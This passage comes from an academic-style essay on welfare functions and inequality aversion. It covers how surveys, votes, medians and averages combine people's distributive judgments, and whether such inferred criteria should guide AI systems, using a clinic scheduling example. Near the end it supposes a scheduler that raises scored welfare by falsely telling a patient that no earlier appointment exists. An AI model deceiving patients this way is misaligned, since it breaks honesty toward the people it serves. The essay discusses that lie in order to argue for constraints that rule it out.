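| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, but the table doesn't support this well. The most efficient of the 20 models achieved 69.46 successes per unit of cost, little more than half of what the simple rule achieved by following recipients' records. Random choice scored higher than 15 of the models. A model that produces a lot of inequality without much efficiency looks more like a poor allocator than a utilitarian one. The researchers' analysis suggests that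 the models did poorly partly because several that rank highly as chatbots relied on the recipients' initial ability ratings instead of their results.

"Utilitarian" is also the wrong word for what the benchmark measures. If welfare is the number of tasks a recipient gets, a utilitarian has no reason to favour the most capable recipients, because each task adds the same amount to total welfare whoever gets it. The successful answers don't benefit anyone in the simulation. The researchers' scoring formula combines equality with productivity, but they didn't ask anyone whether it matched their values, so a high score doesn't mean that a model allocates tasks as people would want.

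The models' choices also changed with the instructions. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with penalties for inequality, or promising rewards for equality, raised the score by 0.08 on average. An α fitted to one version of the prompt would reflect that prompt as much as the model. The 20 models were current in 2025, so their ranking is of little use for judging newer ones, but the problem of wording applies to any model tested this way.

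To compare a model with people, a researcher would have to give both the same questions, such as Layard and Oparina's question about the value of one more point of life satisfaction. If the model's answers matched the British median of 0.48, this could mean that the model had learned how people weigh such gains, or that its training data included the published result. The match also wouldn't show how much people disagree, or whether the model would still match them if the question changed. People's answers can shift a great deal with small changes in presentation, as they did with income brackets in Capozza and Srinivasan's study, and a researcher would have to ask people again to find out whether a model's answers shift in the same way.

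Simulated people can still save effort. Koster and colleagues could not have tested thousands of redistribution rules on real players, and their simulated players were accurate enough to produce a rule that real players voted for. But the researchers built these simulated players from about 4,000 records of people playing the same game, and they held a new vote among real people before drawing any conclusion about what people preferred.

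## Combining many people's welfare functions into one

A survey of a thousand people can produce a thousand different welfare functions. A government that wants a single set of welfare weights then needs a second aggregation rule to combine them.

In *Fairness views and political preferences*, Müller and Renes (2020) show how much people disagree. They asked members of a representative German panel to divide money between two strangers, and paid out 200 of the decisions. Each participant chose twice from four options. Of those who completed the task with reasonable care, 2,189 followed the same criterion both times.

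| Criterion | First choice | Second choice | Share of these people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | (8, 8) | (8, 8) | about 51% |
| Best minimum | (10, 9) | (9, 8) | about 39% |
| Largest total | (15, 7) | (12, 6) | about 9% |
| Best maximum | (16, 2) | (13, 3) | under 1% |

About half of these people preferred (8, 8) to (10, 9), even though (10, 9) gives both strangers more. No power mean ranks (8, 8) above (10, 9), so no p fits their preference and they have none to combine with other people's.

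The other labels are broader than they sound. If we treat the payments as utilities, everyone with a p below about −1.1 picks (10, 9) in the first choice, and the best two options in the second choice tie at p = 0. So somebody with a p of −0.5 would pick the largest total first and the best minimum second. Some of the 486 people Müller and Renes excluded for inconsistency may have had coherent views of this kind.

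Views also varied between groups. People under 35 most often chose the best minimum, and the richest tenth were almost four times as likely as the poorest tenth to choose the largest total. The Chinese students Heufer and colleagues studied were also split between favouring equality and favouring total wealth.

### The median and the mean

Layard and Oparina report the median "for ethical and political reasons", and appeal to the idea that the median voter's view should be decisive. Suppose people vote on α, and everyone prefers values closer to their own. The median then beats any higher value, because everyone at or below the median votes for it, and similarly beats any lower value. Using the median also gives people little reason to exaggerate. If the median is 0.48, somebody with an α of 0.7 counts as one person above it whether they report 0.7 or 7.

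If we take the mean of people's α, they can gain influence by exaggerating, and a single maximin judge makes the mean infinite. The median avoids this because it ignores how far anyone is from it, but that can leave a large minority with no influence. If we order the German respondents by how much they care about equality, the median person chooses (8, 8). Both strangers would then get less money than under (10, 9), for the sake of a principle that nearly half the sample rejects. The majority for equality is also smaller than the survey's margin of error, and among people under 35, the median person would choose (10, 9).

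The median can be more or less egalitarian than the mean. In Layard and Oparina's survey, α is 0.48 at the median and 0.62 at the mean, so the median is less egalitarian. But Cooper and colleagues found the opposite when they estimated the equal level of life satisfaction that would be as good as the UK's actual distribution. The median curve gives 5.69 and the average curve gives 6.53, so the median implies a greater willingness to give up average satisfaction for equality.

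The mean also depends on whether the researcher averages α or the weights it implies, and on whose weight is set to 1. Suppose one judge has α = 0 and another has α = 2, so their mean α is 1. If we set the weight of a person at utility 1 to 1, the judges give a person at utility 9 weights of 1 and 1/81. These average about 0.51, which corresponds to an α of 0.31. If we instead set the weight of the person at utility 9 to 1, the judges give the person at utility 1 weights of 1 and 81. These average 41, which corresponds to an α of 1.69.

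### When the median judge is outvoted

Suppose three judges must choose between the outcomes (6, 6, 1) and (12, 1.1, 1.1), and each judge gives the people in them equal weight.

| Judge | Score of (6, 6, 1) | Score of (12, 1.1, 1.1) | Preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (average) | 4.33 | 4.73 | (12, 1.1, 1.1) |
| p = 0 (Nash) | 3.30 | 2.44 | (6, 6, 1) |
| p = −∞ (minimum) | 1 | 1.1 | (12, 1.1, 1.1) |

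The median judge has p = 0 and prefers (6, 6, 1), but the utilitarian votes for the other outcome because its total is higher, and the maximin judge does so because its minimum is slightly higher. A government that adopted the median p would therefore go against the majority. The median voter argument doesn't rule this out, because it applies to votes on p, and these judges are voting on outcomes.

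The mean p is minus infinity, so using it gives the same choice as the maximin judge's. If that judge's p were −10, the judge would still prefer (12, 1.1, 1.1), but the mean p would be −3, which ranks (6, 6, 1) higher.

Pardeshi and colleagues showed that with two equally weighted people, the preferred outcome changes at most once as p varies. All judges with a p below the switching point therefore agree, and so do all judges above it. The median judge is always on the larger side, and so can't lose such a vote. With three people, the preferred outcome can change twice, as it does here at p ≈ −7.3 and p ≈ 0.78, so judges at the two extremes can vote together against those in the middle.

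Unequal weights make this possible even with two people. If the first person has a weight of 0.75, the utilitarian and the maximin judge prefer (1.1, 10) to (4, 1), while the Nash judge prefers (4, 1). Experiments that ask people to divide money between two equally weighted strangers can't show how common these conflicts are. The conflicts should be rare unless opinion is polarised, because they occur only if more than half the judges fall outside the wide range from −7.3 to 0.78.

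Voting on each decision separately can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose we add a third option, (3, 3, 2). The utilitarian ranks it last, the Nash judge ranks it second and the maximin judge ranks it first. Two judges then prefer (12, 1.1, 1.1) to (6, 6, 1), two prefer (6, 6, 1) to (3, 3, 2), and two prefer (3, 3, 2) to (12, 1.1, 1.1). Every option loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

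A series of votes can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a utilitarian majority takes 2 points from a poor person to give a rich person 3, and a more egalitarian majority later takes 4 points from the rich person to give the poor person 1. Each decision makes sense by the standard of the majority that made it, but together they leave each person one point worse off.

### Averaging the functions themselves

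A vote ignores how strongly each judge prefers an outcome. Averaging the three judges' scores accounts for this and gives 2.88 for (6, 6, 1) and 2.76 for (12, 1.1, 1.1). The Nash judge wins because the gap between that judge's two scores is larger than the other two judges' gaps combined.

If we apply Harsanyi's theorem to judges instead of the people they are judging, it offers an argument for this method. If the judges and society meet the theorem's conditions, society must maximise a weighted sum of the judges' functions. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that they may be chosen arbitrarily.

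This gap is serious because the scale of each function is arbitrary too. In the isoelastic form, a judge with α = 2 scores a person at utility U as −1/U. If somebody falls from 1 to 0.001, a utilitarian counts a loss of about 1, but this judge counts a loss of 999. On a panel with 99 utilitarians and one such judge, the other people being scored would have to gain about 11 points of utility between them before the change raised the sum of the judges' scores. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty (how to act when unsure which moral theory is right) call this kind of domination fanaticism.

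One remedy is to rescale the functions before adding them. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) uses a set of axioms to derive a rule that gives every utility function the same range. Cooper and colleagues instead divide each person's curve by its standard deviation across the UK's current distribution of life satisfaction, to give everybody equal "voting" power. A respondent who is extremely averse to low satisfaction then has most of their influence at the lowest levels and little over differences higher up. This is why the average curve implies less aversion to inequality than the median curve.

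The results then depend on which outcomes the researcher uses for the rescaling. If we use only the two outcomes in the example, every judge's preference has a strength of 1 and the average becomes a majority vote, so (12, 1.1, 1.1) wins. If we also include (10, 10, 10) when setting the ranges, (6, 6, 1) wins, even though no judge has changed their mind about the original two.

Another option is to multiply the judges' scores. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes this Nash product as less fanatical than a sum. As with people's utilities, changing the scale of one judge's scores then doesn't affect the ranking of outcomes, but changing the zero point can. The product of the scores in the table is highest for (6, 6, 1). If each judge counts only the improvement over a fallback outcome of (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), the product is highest for (12, 1.1, 1.1).

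### What happens to minorities

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies the averaging method that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars. It shows that when a researcher averages everybody's weights, a group with 30% of the judges wins fewer than 30% of disputes.

In this model, each group's weights form an arrow, and the average points somewhere between the two arrows. The share of disputes the minority wins is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. A 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes if the arrows are at right angles, but only about 13% if they are 150 degrees apart. Welfare weights are never negative, so the arrows of judges who differ only in those weights are at most 90 degrees apart, and the gap between the minority's size and its share of wins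 is fairly small.

Strategic answers are a greater threat. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always exaggerate enough to make the average match its true view. Whenever their model has a stable outcome, in which neither group wants to change its report, the majority wins every dispute.

Taking a majority vote or the median judgment on each decision gives a united minority no influence if the majority is also united. Picking one judge at random for each decision would let a 30% minority make about 30% of the decisions, and judges would have no reason to lie about their views. However, it would occasionally let someone with extreme views decide.

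*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies voting rules that give minorities their share over a series of decisions. In a test on Moral Machine data, each country's preference model served as a voter in 100 rounds. Approval voting, which is not proportional, matched a single model trained on everybody's answers in 84% of rounds, and both matched the five proportional rules less often. Proportional rules suit a hospital or food charity that makes many similar decisions, but they offer less to a minority that loses a single decision about the tax system.

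Researchers can also report each group's function separately. This keeps minority views visible but leaves someone else to decide how to combine them. Layard and Oparina found an α of 0.49 for men, 0.38 for women, 0.48 for married people and 0.17 for widowed people. They found no significant differences between the UK's four nations, which they consider a reason to use one set of weights throughout the country.

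These differences matter only if they change a decision. In their example of choosing between helping 1,000 people at a life satisfaction of 2 and 1,500 people at 8, the ranking changes at an α of 0.29. Their estimates for both sexes and for every age group, income group and nation are higher, so all these groups favour helping the 1,000. The estimate for widowed people is lower, so they favour helping the 1,500. But many people in a group can disagree with the group's estimate, and somebody has to decide which groups to report.

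### Who chooses the combining rule?

The median and the average can give different answers, so somebody has to choose between them. A researcher could ask the public, but people may disagree about this too, and combining their answers would require a third rule. Cooper and colleagues leave this choice to further research on consensus-building and to ethical discussion.

One reply is that societies already have procedures for settling disagreements. A parliament's authority to choose welfare weights doesn't depend on a survey about how to combine surveys. This reply stops the regress, but it doesn't single out the median α, because a parliament made up of the three judges would vote against the median judge. It also doesn't show that the chosen function is right. Schokkaert and Tarroux warn that majority support doesn't make a view of justice acceptable, and the same applies to a view about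 how to combine people's judgments.

Another reply is that people can agree on policies without agreeing on a function. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, developed an algorithm that finds a small set of policies to cover every p from minus infinity to 1. In a healthcare example, they found three policies. For any p, at least one of them achieves about 60% or more of the best possible score. Decision makers can then compare how these policies affect different age and education groups, instead of arguing about p.

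The same test suggests a compromise for the three judges. For every p up to 1, (6, 6, 1) achieves at least 90% of the better outcome's score, while (12, 1.1, 1.1) falls to about 68% for some values of p. Judges who want to avoid a large loss by anyone's standard could therefore accept (6, 6, 1), even though two of the three would vote against it. This is still a combining rule, and somebody could reject it. The regress disappears only when one policy is best by every standard, and even (10, 9) is not better than (8, 8) by every standard if we count the Germans who preferred equality.

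The literature on moral uncertainty offers more formal methods. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats moral theories as the individuals in a welfare function and weights each theory by its credence, the probability that it is right. We could treat each judge's welfare function as one of these theories, but a theory could still dominate because of its scale. To prevent this, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes giving each theory influence in proportion to its credence alone. This leads to voting, where Arrow's theorem again applies.

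*Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a class of methods that adjust the credences to the context can override a unanimous verdict. Suppose one judge scores option A at 1 and option B at 2, and a second scores A at 10 and B at 11. Both prefer B, but if the method uses the second judge's score for A and the first judge's score for B, A wins by 10 to 2.

Credences also differ in meaning from population shares. Müller and Renes found that 9% of their respondents chose the largest total, but this doesn't make it 9% likely that maximising the total is right. An analyst who uses the shares as credences assumes that every respondent's opinion should count equally, which an opponent of majority rule or an advocate of expert judgment could dispute.

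## Whether inferred criteria should set the values of AI systems

Suppose a clinic has an AI system that schedules treatment, and two possible schedules would leave two patients with utilities of (9, 1) and (4, 4). The developer has to give the system a way to choose. One proposal is to measure which welfare function people endorse and have the system use it whenever the interests of its users, or of other people it affects, conflict. If we treat the utilities as life satisfaction and use Layard and Oparina's median α of 0.48, (9, 1) scores slightly higher, at about 4.04 compared with 4 for (4, 4).

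The proposal's ambition depends on how the clinic uses the 0.48. The clinic could make it the rule, so that the system follows it whatever the result. It could treat it as one input to deliberation, in which doctors, patients and managers consider the figure alongside other arguments and then write the scheduling policy themselves. Or it could use the figure only as a check. For example, the clinic might decide on medical grounds to treat the sickest patients first, learn that most people give the worst-off much less priority than that, and then either explain its reasons or reconsider. An argument for one of these uses may not support another.

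### Why the public's judgments might count

A developer can't stay neutral by not asking people how to weigh their conflicting values. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting one reward model to annotators who disagree already fixes trade-offs between their values. The result is close to a Borda vote, which critics say rewards bland responses that few people object to. Some developers instead train a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution, but someone has to choose the principles. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) quotes the method's inventors, who admitted choosing theirs "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

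The people who make such choices are not a representative sample of the people affected. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics. Companies and private industry had produced the largest share, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Surveys could correct some of this bias, but their samples can be just as unrepresentative, and researchers still write the questions. An α estimated from 2,068 British adults would be an odd choice for a product used worldwide. In the experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, luck decided which of two workers got $6 and which got nothing. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that about 80% of Norwegian spectators split the money equally, but only 55% of American spectators did.

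Gabriel also gives democratic reasons for voting on the principles that AI systems follow. More people live under rules they have endorsed, and everyone's vote counts equally. A vote also gives a principle legitimacy that a good argument can't, because people have agreed to it. Gabriel thinks that systems operating at a national or international scale may need this kind of endorsement and that less powerful ones may not. By that standard, the clinic's scheduler could probably do without a vote, but a system that allocated a country's health budget could not.

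Answering a survey differs from voting. Layard and Oparina's respondents answered a question about policymakers without hearing one another's reasons, and the rest of the population had no say. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and constitutions all fall short where people reasonably disagree, because none of them gives enough reason to think that a controversial output is right, or enough political legitimacy to impose it anyway. The best reply is that a survey can supply a proposal for a parliament, a hospital board or an assembly of patients to adopt, but the authority then comes from the body that adopts it.

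The appeal to reflective equilibrium depends less on the survey answers and is easier to defend. It uses the public's judgments about cases, along with the theorist's own, as evidence for testing general principles. Schokkaert and Tarroux cite David Miller's 1992 work on common-sense opinions about justice and a longer defence of the idea by Wulf Gaertner and Schokkaert, published in 2012.

The dispute over the transfer principle shows how this could work. A theorist who accepts the principle learns that many people reject it when a transfer leaves the poorest person behind. Schokkaert and Tarroux ask whether there might be some truth in that view for societies of more than two people. If there is, the theorist should weaken the principle, as Chateauneuf and Moyes did. Alternatively, the theorist could attribute some of the answers to misunderstanding, which probably played a part in the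 French experiment. Either way, the theorist judges whether the answers are sound instead of just counting them. This supports using an inferred criterion as an input or a check, but gives no reason to build the median α into an AI system.

### Whether popularity can justify a criterion

The fact that the median respondent has an α of 0.48 doesn't imply that a system ought to use 0.48. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that facts about what is don't imply what ought to be unless we add a premise about what ought to be. The missing premise could be that people's moral judgments tend to be right, or that people are entitled to decide.

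Conitzer and colleagues cite a large literature on how voting can improve accuracy, but their claim is about factual questions. The classic result is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people each have an independent 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. We can often find out later which kind of group answered a factual question, but we can't do this for α because we would already need to know the right value.

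People's errors are also unlikely to be independent, since the institutions people grow up with strongly influence their views of fair distribution. Gabriel warns that many serious injustices seemed acceptable to people at the time and that we may be making similar mistakes, so it would be unwise to tie AI systems too closely to present-day morality.

People may be entitled to decide even if they are wrong. Gabriel argues roughly this, describing alignment as a political rather than a metaphysical problem. Even somebody who had found the true moral theory could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, and building it into powerful systems would impose it on those who disagreed. But a popular α is also imposed on those who disagree with it. A patient who thinks α should be 3 still has to live with the clinic's 0.48. The difference is that the patient could have had a say in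 choosing α, which matters only if the procedure gave them one.

Defenders of inferred criteria can also reply that the objection applies to their critics. Gabriel observes that, in practice, a developer can align a system only with somebody's beliefs about value, not with value itself. A critic who rejects the public's α must therefore rely on somebody else's judgment, and that person's opinion doesn't imply an "ought" either. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks experts avoid the problem, but it doesn't show that the public's beliefs are the best ones to use.

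### Answers that people have not thought through

An apparent difference in values may be a difference in beliefs. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a study by Kuhn, who used surveys from 1992 and 1999 to compare the wages that Germans thought people earned with the wages they thought were justified. East and West Germans considered the same amount of inequality justified, but East Germans believed that actual wages were more unequal. East Germans of every age therefore wanted a larger reduction in inequality than West Germans did, which could be mistaken for an effect of communism on their values.

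A researcher who inferred α from the demand for redistribution would have built the East Germans' beliefs about wages into the inferred welfare function. An AI system that combined this function with accurate wage data could redistribute more than the East Germans wanted.

Schokkaert and Tarroux consider it premature to base tax policy directly on the kind of results they survey. The questions are simple, the experiments are stylised, and people change their views when they learn more. This caution applies even more to an automated system, which may act on an estimate thousands of times before anyone reviews it.

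The natural reply is to ask better questions. Researchers can give people the relevant facts, show them what their answers imply, and let them revise, as Lee and colleagues did with the food charity. This is better than correcting the answers afterwards, which Conitzer and colleagues consider with some unease. Anyone who corrects an answer assumes that the person has true values hidden behind it, and may discard real information. Somebody could also use corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. For example, a clinic that wanted a higher α could drop the respondents who found Layard and Oparina's question senseless.

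### Unjust majorities

Considered judgments can still be unjust, and common ways of combining them give a majority a lot of power. In the model that Feffer and colleagues built to study averaging on the Moral Machine, a majority can win every dispute by exaggerating its views. They argue informally that its members can do this without conspiring, because each person only has to know the sizes of the groups and which way the average currently points. Regular users of an AI system could learn which way the average points by watching what the system does.

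Losing a dispute is not in itself an injustice, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer examples of injustice. If most annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a model trained on their judgments will harm the people such material targets. One of the paper's remedies is to choose annotators from the people a harm affects most, who also tend to know more about it. Another is to give affected people a veto. For example, copyright holders could have the right to refuse a model that can reproduce their stories, even though most users might enjoy it.

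An inferred welfare function gives minorities some protection if researchers learn only α and keep everybody's weight equal. Such a function scores (9, 1) and (1, 9) the same, so a majority can't make its own members' gains count double. The majority could still pick a low α because its members expect to do well. The protection disappears if researchers also learn the weights from the public.

Prejudice can also enter through the utilities. Gabriel points out that some people want others to fail, and that people who have had few opportunities may learn to expect little. Suppose the worse-off patient has lived with pain for so long that they rate their utility at 4, when most people would rate the same condition 1. The system then receives (9, 4) instead of (9, 1) and gives that patient less priority, whatever α the public chose.

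A defender of inferred criteria needs to add limits that no majority can remove, such as rights against discrimination. This is reasonable, but the limits can't come from the survey, because they are meant to hold even when most people would give them up.

### Choices that come before the data

Seth Baum, who studies the ethics of AI, identifies three choices that social choice theory seems unable to settle. They concern standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). In the clinic's case, each of these choices can reverse the decision, because (9, 1) and (4, 4) tie at an α of 0.5:

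| Choice | Option | α | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | People aged 55 and over | 0.36 | (9, 1) |
| | People under 35 | 0.55 | (4, 4) |
| Measurement | Direct question about one more point | 0.48 | (9, 1) |
| | Gambles over a whole society | roughly 1.8 to 3.5 | (4, 4) |
| Aggregation | Median of the direct answers | 0.48 | (9, 1) |
| | Mean of the direct answers | 0.62 | (4, 4) |

The gambles come from Cooper and colleagues' study, and the other estimates from Layard and Oparina's. A developer who wanted either schedule could cite a published number to justify it.

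Standing is the hardest of the three to settle by asking people, because somebody must first decide whom to ask. Gabriel asks whether the interests of future generations and animals count. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children and animals might need representatives to speak for them, but the representatives would have to guess their views. For adults, they mention random samples, citizens' assemblies and elected representatives, which could also produce different values of α.

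The best reply is that every method faces Baum's choices. A developer who invents a rule alone also decides who has standing, by giving it to one person. The choices also don't always change the decision. If the clinic's second schedule gave (4.5, 4.5) instead of (4, 4), the two schedules would tie at an α of about 0.26, and every estimate in the table would favour the equal schedule. Baum is right that data alone cannot set a system's values, but data could still settle many particular decisions.

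### Where a welfare function could fit in an AI system

Conitzer and colleagues propose a specific place for one. A developer would train a model to predict how each person in a representative sample would rate a response y to a prompt x. With $r_i(x, y)$ as person i's predicted rating, the reward for the response would be

$$R(x, y) = W\big(r_1(x, y), \dots, r_N(x, y)\big)$$

where W is a welfare function. A developer could insert the public's α here. Conitzer and colleagues leave W open and say that social choice theory needs a good deal more research before anyone can answer such questions well. Their main aim is to replace the hidden rule in ordinary training with an explicit one that people can examine. The formula doesn't solve the problem of utility, since a high rating for a response is different from being well off.

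They also ask whether everybody needs to share one system. Friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up, and people who dislike a chatbot's values could build another. But the clinic's patients are competing for the same doctors, so splitting up wouldn't give each group its own schedule.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject aggregate preferences as a target for AI alignment. They consider a single powerful system that infers everyone's preferences, estimates humanity's social welfare function and maximises it. They object that comparing utilities across people already requires moral assumptions, and that the planning would take an impractical amount of computation. They also think that no developer has the incentives to build such a system to be impartial, and that allowing one would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. These objections are strong against a single global planner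 but much weaker against a clinic's scheduler.

Their distinction between the rule a system follows and the standard that makes an outcome right does apply to the clinic. A utilitarian clinic might still tell its system to prioritize the sickest patients, because it can observe symptoms more reliably than utilities. People's answers about α might likewise describe the right standard but make a poor rule for a machine. They think a system should treat the preferences that researchers collect as information about what we care about.

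Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms for its role, negotiated by the people it affects. Self-driving cars, for instance, should follow the rules of the road. If people can't agree, developers could estimate what they would agree to, and each group could run its own system where it would have little effect on outsiders. They expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a scale for ranking every outcome. But the clinic's system decides who waits, so its norms must include a rule for trading one patient's interests against another's. Surveys of inequality aversion could help the negotiators guess which rules people would accept.

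Gabriel also looks for principles that people with different values could accept, and suggests several ways to find them. One is to start from existing agreement, for instance on human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance that hides both their moral beliefs and their position in society. Gabriel tentatively expects people behind the veil to favour egalitarian or prioritarian principles, and says that a strong version would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well-off.

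Experiments can test that prediction. Few of Schildberg-Hörisch's students chose the maximin option behind the veil, and nearly all of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred to maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum. These results count against the strong version of the prediction but not against a milder priority for the worst-off. The evidence is weak because no experimenter can make participants forget their moral beliefs.

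Gabriel's later paper with Geoff Keeling, *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), argues that developers must be able to justify a system's operation to the people it affects. It says that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness don't provide enough guidance when those people's claims conflict, so systems should follow principles that emerge from a fair process. On this account, how the clinic arrived at its α matters as much as the value itself. The clinic could better justify using 0.48 if patients had debated and chosen it than if a researcher had found it in a survey. Even a fair process might not be enough, because Gabriel argues in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that some uses of AI must also support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. These requirements could override the public's median α if it were zero.

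Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, are more hostile to human preferences. They argue that even coherent, locally accepted preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. They would train AI systems to be competent, subject to constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no amount of approval or success can outweigh. They also object to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach because people who tolerate bribery, for example, might negotiate a norm that permits it.

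A welfare function needs constraints of this kind. Suppose the clinic's system could raise total welfare by falsely telling a patient that no earlier appointment exists. The function depends only on the resulting utilities, so lying may score higher than telling the truth. Kazeev and Phan would exclude the lie before comparing any scores.

Kazeev and Phan's case against preferences is less convincing when applied to α. Much of their evidence concerns people who reward flattery or hold false beliefs, which is quite different from choosing between (9, 1) and (4, 4) for two strangers. They also leave a wide range of legitimate value trade-offs open to pluralism, and this seems to be one of them. They defend their constraints partly as what people want from AI on reflection, so they too rely on considered human judgments.

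### When an inferred criterion would deserve weight

Using a criterion only as a check requires the least from the evidence. Even a rough survey can show a developer that a rule is far from what people accept, and the developer can still defend the rule. If a criterion is to shape the rule, people should still endorse it after they have seen what it does. Gabriel asks for this kind of stability from any principle for AI. A first answer isn't enough to establish it, since two English studies of health inequality found that a single exercise or video could greatly reduce people's inequality aversion. The clinic could show respondents a month of schedules under an α of 0.48, including the patients who did badly, and ask them again.

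Different methods should also support the same decision, even if they produce different values of α. When the choice is between (9, 1) and (4.5, 4.5), the direct question and the gambles both support the equal schedule, so the system could reasonably go ahead. When the choice is between (9, 1) and (4, 4), they support different schedules, and the system should pass the case to a person instead of relying on whichever estimate the developer installed. If this happened often, the clinic would learn that its criterion was too uncertain to automate.

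Applying the number takes judgment as well. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case, and cites findings that the stated principles conflict or don't favour either response in a substantial share of preference data. Even with an α of 0.48, which is far more precise than an instruction to be fair, the clinic still has to decide whether a patient's family belongs in the utility vector, and whether a patient who missed two appointments has a weaker claim than one who never had any. The clinic should test the criterion on its own cases, because people who agree on the number may disagree about those cases.

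The clinic should publish how much people disagree, along with the number it chose. Patients could then see that the mean of the same answers would have reversed a close decision, and that younger and older respondents would have chosen differently. The clinic should also say who chose the sample, the question and the method of combining the answers. Without this information, patients could mistake 0.48 for a measurement of society's values, when it depends partly on those choices.

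Finally, the patient who ends up with a utility of 1 should be able to find out that the system traded their interests against another person's, have a staff member reconsider the case, and argue for changing α itself. An appeal that corrected only individual mistakes would leave an unjust criterion in place. For the same reason, the body that adopted the criterion should have to review it at fixed intervals, using new evidence and the objections of people who lost under it.
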